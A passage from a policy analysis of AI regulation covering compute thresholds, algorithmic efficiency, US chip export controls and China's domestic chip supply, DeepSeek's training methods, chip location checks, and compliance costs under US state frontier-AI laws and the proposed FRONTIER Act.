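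There is no good public evidence of AI developers clustering below 10^25 FLOP, but clustering would be hard to see. Many companies no longer publish their training compute, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Only providers that reach the threshold must notify the Commission. It can ask the others for their technical documentation, which must describe the computing resources they used, so it could check for clustering.

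The clearest case of a leading developer using less training compute had nothing to do with a threshold. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's duties for these models began to apply. Epoch AI thinks it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Both models were almost certainly well above the 10^25 threshold, so the reduction did not exempt OpenAI from the duties. Epoch thinks OpenAI had found it could gain more from extra reasoning training on a smaller model than from a larger initial training run. Competitors were also pressing it to release something soon. Epoch expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6.

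GPT-5 supports Hooker's argument that compute is an unreliable guide to capability, because it was better than an older model despite using less compute. It also shows that developers switch methods for commercial reasons, so a model falling below a threshold isn't evidence that the threshold influenced its developer's choice of methods.

### How fast methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP using only 10^25 FLOP in about 27 months. Their range for the halving time is five to 14 months, so this could take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year,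 which would reduce the time to 20 months.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important innovations from the same period on small models and could explain only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier estimate implies. Most of the gain the paper could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. A developer that stays small therefore gets less out of some new methods. Effective compute is also harder to define, because the same method has a different value at different scales.

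Ordinary progress in efficiency weakens the case that thresholds drive efficiency research. In the example above, the small developer would change its plans to avoid a run that exceeded the threshold by up to 26%. If efficiency triples every year, it can wait two and a half months and get the same performance from a run below the threshold, without doing any extra research.

Developers have a large commercial incentive to improve efficiency even without regulation. A developer that cuts the compute needed for a $100 million training run to a third saves about $67 million, or can spend the same money on a better model. Leading developers have mostly chosen the better model, which is why their training compute has kept growing even as their methods improved. For a company far above the threshold, a duty to run safety tests and file reports adds little to that incentive. It could matter more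 to a small company, but small companies probably account for less of the research that advances the whole field.

### Would a cap redirect research?

A cap is different because no developer may cross it, however much it is willing to pay. The leading developers would have a strong reason to move staff from scaling up training runs to improving methods. Whether methods improve faster as a result depends on how much the cap, or the chip limits that come with it, hampers experiments.

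The table uses the earlier example of a three-year cap at 10^26 FLOP and assumes that methods would improve threefold a year without the cap. It shows what would happen to developers outside the leading group who train on a small, fixed amount of compute, if new methods reach them promptly.

| Yearly improvement under the cap | Total gain after three years | Effect on small developers |
|---|---|---|
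| Twofold | 8 times | 13 months behind |
| Threefold | 27 times | No change |
| Fourfold | 64 times | 9 months ahead |

With a fourfold gain from better methods, small developers would reach any dangerous capability within their means up to nine months sooner than without the cap. The leading developers would still be much weaker than without it, because the better methods would offset only a small part of the 125-fold growth in compute they had missed. The cap would backfire only if it increased the danger from many small developers by more than it reduced the danger from a few large ones.

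The evidence on which row is more likely is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100 chips, and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. That result is inconvenient for his side, since he works at the pro-halt Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But he did not weight the innovations by importance, and the half that needed more compute may have mattered more. He also found that the compute used for the more demanding innovations had been doubling every year.

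Other studies suggest that a broad limit on compute would slow research. In the AI Futures Model run described earlier, stopping all growth in compute from 2027 delayed automated coding by nine years. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate whether researchers can replace compute with their own effort. Labour substituted for compute fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

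These results concern whether methods would keep improving, and none shows them improving faster under a cap. The usual example of scarcity speeding up progress is DeepSeek, which trained its models on a limited supply of chips, though how much scarcity contributed is disputed. The effect of scarcity on innovation is better measured in energy. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) found in US patent data that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increases patenting on energy-saving technology by about 3.5%. So scarcity can redirect research, but the comparison is imperfect because AI researchers need compute to run their experiments, while the inventors in that study could still run their laboratories when energy became expensive.

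The design of a cap therefore matters. If it limits only single training runs, developers can use all their chips for experiments, and the fourfold row becomes more plausible. If it limits the total supply of chips, it also restricts experiments, which probably slows progress in methods. Even then, any methods researchers find will still work after the cap ends, for anyone who learns of them.

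## Chip export controls and China's own supply

Since October 2022, the United States has used chip export controls to try to limit how much training compute China can get. No government has capped training compute, but these controls are the largest real test of what happens when one country denies another compute.

The Commerce Department wanted the first controls to restrict China's access to high-end chips with possible military uses, hinder its work on supercomputers and stop it making advanced chips itself, according to *A Seismic Shift*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Preventing AI accidents was not among these aims. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*

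Some supporters have since added a safety argument. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei said that if America were two years ahead, its developers might spend six months of that making their models safe, but that if the two countries were level, neither could slow down. The controls would therefore backfire if they left China with stronger AI than it would otherwise have had, or if they had shrunk the American lead by the time developers needed it.

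Critics expect export controls to backfire in stages. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy worse ones at home, and the revenue helps domestic chipmakers improve. Chinese AI developers with too few chips learn to get more out of each one. Eventually China has a supply chain that needs nothing from America or its allies. Washington can then no longer threaten to cut off China's supply, or use features built into American chips to check whether China is keeping an agreement on AI safety.

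The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes too far in arguing that the controls block any such agreement. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, two weeks after Washington tightened the controls, and the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva the following May. But neither produced a binding commitment.

### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections on its H100 chip from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. It could then sell the result, the H800, in China without a licence.

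In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but slightly faster memory access. That made it poor for training models but good for running them.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 as well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an estimate that this would cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter. The administration reversed the ban in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the H20. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, the ban had alarmed Chinese officials, who began pushing companies towards domestic chips.

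President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is almost seven times as fast as the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the January rule that followed. The Commerce Department would review each sale individually, exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, and a US laboratory had to test the chips first. The US government also charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

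This time Beijing held the chips back. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

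Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the Trump administration had tightened its scrutiny of chip exports the day before.

Financial Express also repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. If each cost $25,000 to $30,000, the quarter's $2.4 billion would have paid for only 80,000 to 96,000 of them, so the 600,000 figure may be too high. But even a much smaller stock means that Beijing, as well as Washington, was keeping Nvidia's chips out of China.

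### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Shanghai company SMIC manufactures most of them. SMIC does not publish how many advanced chips it makes, so the best clue to its output is the number of chips Huawei ships.

Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*, an article in a Vietnamese newspaper, says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 a year earlier. That gave it 28% of the Chinese market, while Nvidia had 34% with 678,000 chips. The article gives no source for these numbers, and its Nvidia figure is consistent with Kessler's testimony only if hardly any of the Nvidia chips were H200s. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, claims that Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that nobody has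 verified this. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese companies would have half of the domestic AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

Chip counts overstate Huawei's supply of computing power because its chips are slower. Recent Ascend chips have between half and four-fifths of the H200's speed, depending on the model and the type of arithmetic, so Huawei's shipments for the half-year equal roughly 290,000 to 460,000 H200s. If the Reuters figure is right, Beijing was holding up more computing power in Hong Kong than Huawei had delivered in six months.

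Huawei is catching up with older Nvidia chips. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. ServerNews gives the new date as early 2027. According to specifications Huawei published in 2025, the 960 would roughly match the calculating speed of Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024. Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them, which uses more electricity.

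Huawei's shipments also overstate what China can make by itself. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC in Taiwan had produced more than two million Ascend processors for Huawei, which had ordered them through other companies to get around the controls. Huawei's 910C chip combines two of these processors, so the stock was enough for about a million 910Cs. Some of the chips Huawei shipped in 2025, and perhaps in 2026, probably contained processors made in Taiwan.

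SMIC can make other advanced chips in bulk. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* that Huawei has shipped over 100 million phones and other devices with its Kirin chips since 2023. But phone chips are much smaller than AI chips, so a flaw in the silicon ruins less of it. SMIC also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which makes its best chips slower and more expensive to produce.

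Xu admits that Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. This weakens the first stage of the critics' argument, at least for now. If a manufacturer already sells everything it makes, another ban on Nvidia's chips lets it charge more and earn more, but it can't increase output until new factories open. For the same reason, letting Nvidia sell H200s would hardly have slowed Huawei in 2026. Over several years, a ban could have a larger effect, because investors are more willing to fund a factory if they expect its customers to have no other supplier.

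The controls had the perverse effect of increasing other countries' sales to China of the machines that new chip factories need. Using monthly trade data up to August 2024, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) estimate in *Throwing sand in the chips* that the controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. But exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other countries rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. Much of the increase came from the European Union and Japan.

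*Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, from the South Korean research institute KIEP, instead reports a 32.5% fall in China's equipment imports after October 2022. The fall was largest in areas with foreign-owned factories, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. Timing may partly explain the difference, since Bonnet and colleagues see the increase only after about eight months. Chinese companies may have bought extra machines while they still could. If so, the controls brought some purchases forward, and it is too early to say whether they increased the total.

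### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model it published in December 2024, and said V3's final training run cost only $5.6 million. Many people concluded that the chip controls had failed, or had led Chinese engineers to learn to manage without American computing power.

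The cost figure covers only chip time for the training run and leaves out staff, earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800 chips for 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The run was still cheap compared with that of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, which took 11 times as many chip-hours (30.8 million) on the similar H100.

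Most of DeepSeek's savings came from four techniques:

- **Mixture of experts.** V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text. Google researchers had published the basic idea for language models in 2017, and DeepSeek divided the model into many more, smaller parts.
- **Compressed attention.** A language model has to keep a record of the text it has already read. DeepSeek found a way to compress this record, which makes the model much cheaper to run.
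- **Low-precision arithmetic.** DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, so each chip could do up to twice as many calculations.
- **Managing the connections.** DeepSeek arranged the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. It reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data.

Only the last looks like a direct response to the controls, because Nvidia had slowed the H800's connections to comply with them. The other three would save money for any developer.

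DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips of a type that was legal to export to China until October 2023. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the controls began. V3 therefore shows what a skilled team could do with chips that the first rule allowed, but it is weak evidence of how that team would have done with Chinese ones. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a later model on Ascend chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek has since published software to make Huawei's chips easier to use.

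#### Was DeepSeek ahead of the trend?

Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that V3 was no more efficient than one should have expected. He estimated that efficiency improves fourfold a year, and he judged V3 weaker than the leading American models of about a year earlier, by roughly a factor of two in training compute. Together, these estimates imply that V3 should have been about eight times cheaper to train than those models.

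At $5.6 million for V3, an eightfold saving implies that the American models cost about $45 million. Amodei said Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so V3 was roughly on trend. If costs were falling only threefold a year, the expected saving would be sixfold and the implied cost $34 million, still in that range. But Amodei runs a competitor and favours export controls, and outsiders can't check his figure for Claude or his judgement of how much weaker V3 was.

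Export controls may have contributed to DeepSeek's gains even though those gains were on trend, because DeepSeek might have fallen below the trend if it could have bought all the chips it wanted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a Brookings article suggesting that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

The controls backfire this way only if the gain in efficiency more than offsets the loss of chips. A developer with half as many chips must get twice as much out of each one to keep the same effective computing power. If scarcity makes it 50% more efficient, it still has only 75% of what it would have had. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, evidently didn't think the controls had left his company better off. He told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the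 ban on advanced chips was.

The balance could change if Chinese developers obtain more chips, legally or otherwise, and combine them with DeepSeek's efficient methods. But DeepSeek published those methods, and American companies with far more chips could use them too.

### Do controls make the target more inventive?

Economists have tested this with earlier restrictions. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule on goods that China's military could use. The US government first proposed to restrict 77 categories of product, then dropped 18 after a review, so the researchers could compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

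The rule reduced affected firms' imports of the restricted products by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% overall, compared with the other firms. But the affected firms' spending on research and development rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the restricted products.

The increase among suppliers is small in absolute terms, from about two patents a year per 100 firms to about nine. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule, so a company that began making a restricted product because of the rule would look like an existing supplier that had become more inventive. In a stricter comparison of closely matched importers, the increase in patents remains, but the increase in research spending is no longer statistically significant.

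*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) finds the opposite for companies on the Entity List, whose suppliers need a licence to send them American goods and technology. After the US government listed a company, the company's patents fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% adjusted for quality. The decline came entirely from companies that had worked with American inventors. Chinese companies in fields that supply technology to the listed companies filed slightly more patents.

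Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that listing also reduces a company's revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%, without making it more likely to become insolvent. They can't see whether listed companies shift business to new affiliates, so the true loss may be smaller. They also cite several studies in which listed companies increased their research or patenting, contrary to what Cao and colleagues found.

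These results may be compatible. The 2007 rule restricted particular products, which left a clear gap for importers and their suppliers to fill. Listing a company can cut it off from American partners, software and parts all at once. The chip controls do some of both, since they restrict particular chips for all of China and Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019. So the listing may have hurt Huawei even as the wider controls brought it customers.

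Even the fear of losing supplies can encourage innovation. *Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change* (Flynn, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines American industries that depend on imports from politically unstable countries. When an industry's exposure to such risk rose by one standard deviation, its patenting rose by about 22%. In the paper's data for other countries, the response was stronger when the risk came from a country that was not an ally, and it occurred almost entirely in countries that already innovated a great deal. Both conditions apply to China, which already innovates a great deal and is not an ally of the United States.

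This suggests that lifting a ban doesn't fully undo its effects. The United States blocked the H20 for only about three months, but a Chinese company planning a data centre now has to allow for another ban. It also suggests that a promise of stable access to some chips might reduce China's incentive to replace them if Chinese officials believed it, which they might not.

None of these papers measures what the 2022 chip controls did to Chinese innovation. Patents are also a poor guide to innovation, because a company can patent a chip design long before it can manufacture the chip cheaply and in large numbers.

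### Would China have done it anyway?

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, which led to a target of producing 70% of the chips the country needed by 2025. Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in August 2019. By the summer of 2022, a few months before the controls, analysts at TechInsights had found that SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips, the generation that Huawei's recent AI chips depend on.

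Some of this history supports the defenders of the controls less than it seems to, because Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in May 2019, which gave Chinese companies reason to fear a ban well before October 2022. The plans of 2014 and 2015 are better evidence of what China would have done without American pressure. They provided plenty of money but few customers for Chinese AI chips, because Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He was lobbying against the controls, but there is little doubt that the share fell.

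The controls have also held Chinese developers back, as intended. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded that the controls had given America a commanding lead in important respects, but left open whether that lead would last. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

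Both sides could be right at different times. Suppose that without controls, Chinese developers would have bought 100 units of computing power in the first year, and their purchases would then have grown 2.5-fold each year, the rate at which world sales of AI computing power are growing. With controls, they get only 20 units in the first year, but their supply grows faster.

| Yearly growth under the controls | Years until the supply overtakes the no-controls path |
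|---|---|
| 3 times | 8.8 |
| 3.5 times | 4.8 |
| 4 times | 3.4 |

Until then, the controls reduce the computing power China adds each year. If the most dangerous systems arrive within three years, the controls help in all three rows, even though they eventually backfire in each. Someone who expects the danger to come in 15 years has much more reason to worry about the long-run effect.

China doesn't yet seem to be on any of these paths. Huawei shipped 1.9 times as many Ascend chips as it had a year earlier. Each chip would also have had to become about 30% faster just to keep pace with 2.5-fold growth in computing power. Other Chinese chipmakers may have grown more quickly, and Huawei's new factories could speed up its growth.

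Chinese chipmakers don't get all the money that Nvidia loses. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, modelled a complete halt to American chip sales to China. In the model, American companies lost about $77 billion in the first year, and companies in mainland China gained only $9 billion of it. Most of the rest went to South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan. The model covers all kinds of chips, though, and the Chinese share would probably be larger for AI chips, because those countries sell few products that China is allowed to buy in place of Nvidia's.

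### Chips that report where they are

The loss of leverage matters most for safety if governments want to use chips to monitor AI development. A modest form of monitoring is checking which country a chip is in. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes five milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. For a chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has been moved, since the network may be congested, but a chip that never replies fast enough is worth inspecting.

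In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. On 31 July, two weeks after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, citing the American calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or remote off-switches, but Chinese officials pressed companies to justify buying H20s, and sales never recovered.

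A monitoring feature backfires if it drives buyers to unmonitored chips. The summons is weak evidence that this happened. The H20 had no such feature, so Beijing was reacting to a proposal. Beijing also wanted to help Huawei, and officials took offence, according to the *Financial Times*, when the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, talked of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Financial Express doesn't list location checks among the conditions for selling the H200, yet Beijing restricted that chip as well. Its concern about tracking may have been sincere, but it would probably have restricted Nvidia's chips anyway.

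The checks matter more in countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent chips and smugglers buy them. Data centre operators there who object to being monitored have few alternatives, because Huawei says it has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale while it can't meet demand at home. They will have more alternatives if Huawei's output catches up with Chinese demand. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed location software that customers can choose to install. Because the software is optional, it is less likely to scare off buyers, but it also won't hinder smugglers.

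The damage a separate Chinese supply chain would do to a future safety agreement depends on the agreement. The United States can impose conditions on American chips without China's consent, but it would lose that power over any developer that switched to Huawei. An agreement between the two countries would need China's consent whoever made the chips. China could let inspectors count the chips leaving SMIC's few advanced factories. Such inspections would be harder to arrange than a feature built into every Nvidia chip, and China would have more freedom to refuse them.

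### Telling cause from coincidence

The growth of China's chip industry since 2022 would count as evidence of backfire only if the controls caused it. The best available comparison is with older types of chip, such as those used in cars and household appliances, which the American controls mostly did not cover. CSIS reports that Chinese capacity to make these chips grew four times faster than global demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half the world's total. Chinese industrial policy can evidently produce rapid growth in chipmaking without a ban on the chips in question.

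If the controls matter, Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic market should have grown faster after October 2022 for chips just above the performance limits than for similar chips just below them. Researchers could also use purchase records to check when chipmakers ordered new equipment. A production line that SMIC ordered in early 2022 can't have been a response to a rule published that October, though it might have been a response to earlier US restrictions on Huawei.

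It would be harder to separate the effects of Washington's restrictions from those of Beijing's, because Beijing tightened its own partly in reaction. The most useful period to study is January to November 2026, when Washington allowed H200 sales and Beijing mostly didn't. If Chinese chipmakers invested as eagerly in those months as they had under the American ban, that would suggest they were relying on Beijing's policy to bring them customers. It wouldn't show whether Beijing would have adopted that policy if Washington had never banned the H20.

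The natural way to test whether scarcity drives better methods is to compare Chinese developers that can rent large numbers of Nvidia chips abroad with those that can't. If it does, the developers with fewer chips should reduce the compute needed for a given performance faster than the others, and the difference should widen after each new restriction. If both groups improve at the same rate as American companies, Amodei's explanation is better.

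Nvidia's decision to stop shipping to China in November 2026 is a further test of whether losing a foreign competitor speeds up Chinese production. Huawei had published its schedule for new chips two months earlier, when its customers could still hope to get H200s. If the loss does speed up production, Huawei should eventually beat that schedule or expand its output by more than it had planned. This may take years, because SMIC first has to obtain the chipmaking machines.

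## Compliance costs and barriers to entry

A rule can entrench incumbents even if it treats every company the same, because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose every AI developer has to spend $10 million a year on safety plans, tests, reports and auditors, enough to employ 20 specialists at $500,000 each. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year and 20% for one earning $50 million. The smaller company has to raise more money or do less research, and the expense will deter some founders from starting a company at all.

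American accounting rules show how much more heavily compliance costs can fall on small companies than on large ones. In 2006, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had tightened financial controls at listed companies, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared what companies paid their auditors. The typical company with a stock market value of $75 million or less paid $1.14 for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion.

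The gap may be wider in AI, because the leaders were already doing much of what the laws require. California's legislators noted in their 2025 law, SB 53, that the major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does. The leaders therefore pay little extra, while a newcomer has to build everything from nothing. This matters only if the newcomer has to comply.

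### Who has to comply

A company with $50 million in annual revenue would escape most of these costs under the three state laws on frontier models. *California SB 53* (2025, from AGORA's public database), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use nearly identical definitions. All three apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they reserve their heavier duties for developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

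A developer above the compute line but below the revenue line must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Above the revenue line, it must also publish and follow a safety framework and regularly summarise the risks from using its models internally. New York makes these large developers register and share the cost of the office that supervises them. Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

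Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since frontier developers operate in all three states. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would override the laws' main requirements. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The bill has three tiers, and the upper two depend on money as well as compute (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination in its June framework for regulating advanced AI.

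| Rule | Training compute | Who has the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, both over 36 months |
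| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million a year or AI research spending over $1 billion a year |

These differences look technical, but they lead to quite different results for unusual companies. The ones below are invented.

| Company | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a 10^24 model and $50 million in revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
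| Laboratory with a 2 × 10^26 model, no revenue, spending $1.5 billion a year | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Laboratory with a 2 × 10^26 model, $20 million a year in revenue, spending $400 million a year | Lighter duties | Large | Exempt |
| Carmaker with a 2 × 10^26 model, $100 billion in revenue, little of it from AI, spending $400 million a year on AI | Heavier duties | Large | Exempt |
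| Company with a 5 × 10^25 model and $600 million in AI revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

A $10 million compliance bill would add only 2.5% to the $400 million that the laboratory in the opening calculation spends on AI each year. The same bill would equal half of the laboratory's $20 million in revenue, but spending is a better measure of what a company can afford when it runs on investors' money and has little revenue.

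For the same reason, a revenue threshold can exempt a rich company that builds dangerous models. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without a product to sell. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have only the lighter duties under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act until its revenue passed the threshold. New York's law originally avoided this because, JD Supra reports, it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The legislature later replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

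Legislators drew these lines to protect smaller companies. SB 53 states that it aims to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but also that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks too. In a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the FRONTIER Act covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That may well be true today, but critics have reasons to doubt that the exemptions will keep protecting newcomers.

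### Cheaper compute brings in more developers

As computing prices fall, a fixed compute threshold covers cheaper training runs. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting enough compute for a 10^26-operation run cost at least $100 million in 2024. If computing power per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, a run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $20 million in 2028 and $9 million in 2030.

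*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed the 10^26 threshold, with 90% confidence in each range. Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, from 12 developers. Very few had passed 10^26, among them xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Later counts are less reliable because developers publish less about their training.

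Forecasts of the number of models overstate how many companies would be affected. Epoch's count averages about 2.5 models per developer. At that ratio, 45 to 148 models would come from 18 to 59 developers, and probably fewer, because the leading developers release new models so often. Many of those developers would also fall below the revenue threshold and face only the lighter duties.

The danger to newcomers is greater in the EU, where the threshold is ten times lower and applies regardless of a company's revenue. If a 10^25 FLOP training run cost $10 million in 2024, it would cost $2 million in 2028. A company that then had to spend $2 million to meet the EU's requirements for such models would spend as much on compliance as on compute.

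Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But a developer couldn't be sure whether its next model would be covered without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, which they may keep secret. California's yearly review of its definitions has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them.

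The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but never lower them. That helps smaller developers, but if better methods made a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### The jump at the line

A company that crosses a regulatory threshold takes on new duties all at once. At a threshold of $500 million in revenue, a $10 million compliance bill is 2% of revenue. That is a lot for a supermarket, but an AI company whose revenue triples every year grows by 2% in about a week, so it has no reason to stay small to avoid the bill.

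A slower-growing company might deliberately stay below a regulatory threshold. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied American companies that could delay complying with the most expensive part of Sarbanes-Oxley as long as outside investors' shares were worth less than $75 million. Some stayed below the threshold by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. An AI developer that did the same would more likely be a specialist company with a steady business than a challenger to the leaders.

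The FRONTIER Act's first threshold comes at a more awkward moment, because its revenue requirement of $50 million over three years is so low that a laboratory with $1 billion in spending would meet it with its first successful product. The company would then have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor, register and pay a fee, unless the Act was less than nine months old. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer needs a second, licensed reviewer as well as the auditor. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that each tier adds its duties to those of the tiers below.

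All these laws count affiliates, so that a big company can't hide a frontier laboratory in a small subsidiary. A start-up that sells itself to Google or Microsoft therefore joins the heavier tier immediately, but its new owner already has the lawyers and safety staff to comply. An independent start-up has to pay for its own, which would give it one more reason to sell to an incumbent if compliance became expensive.

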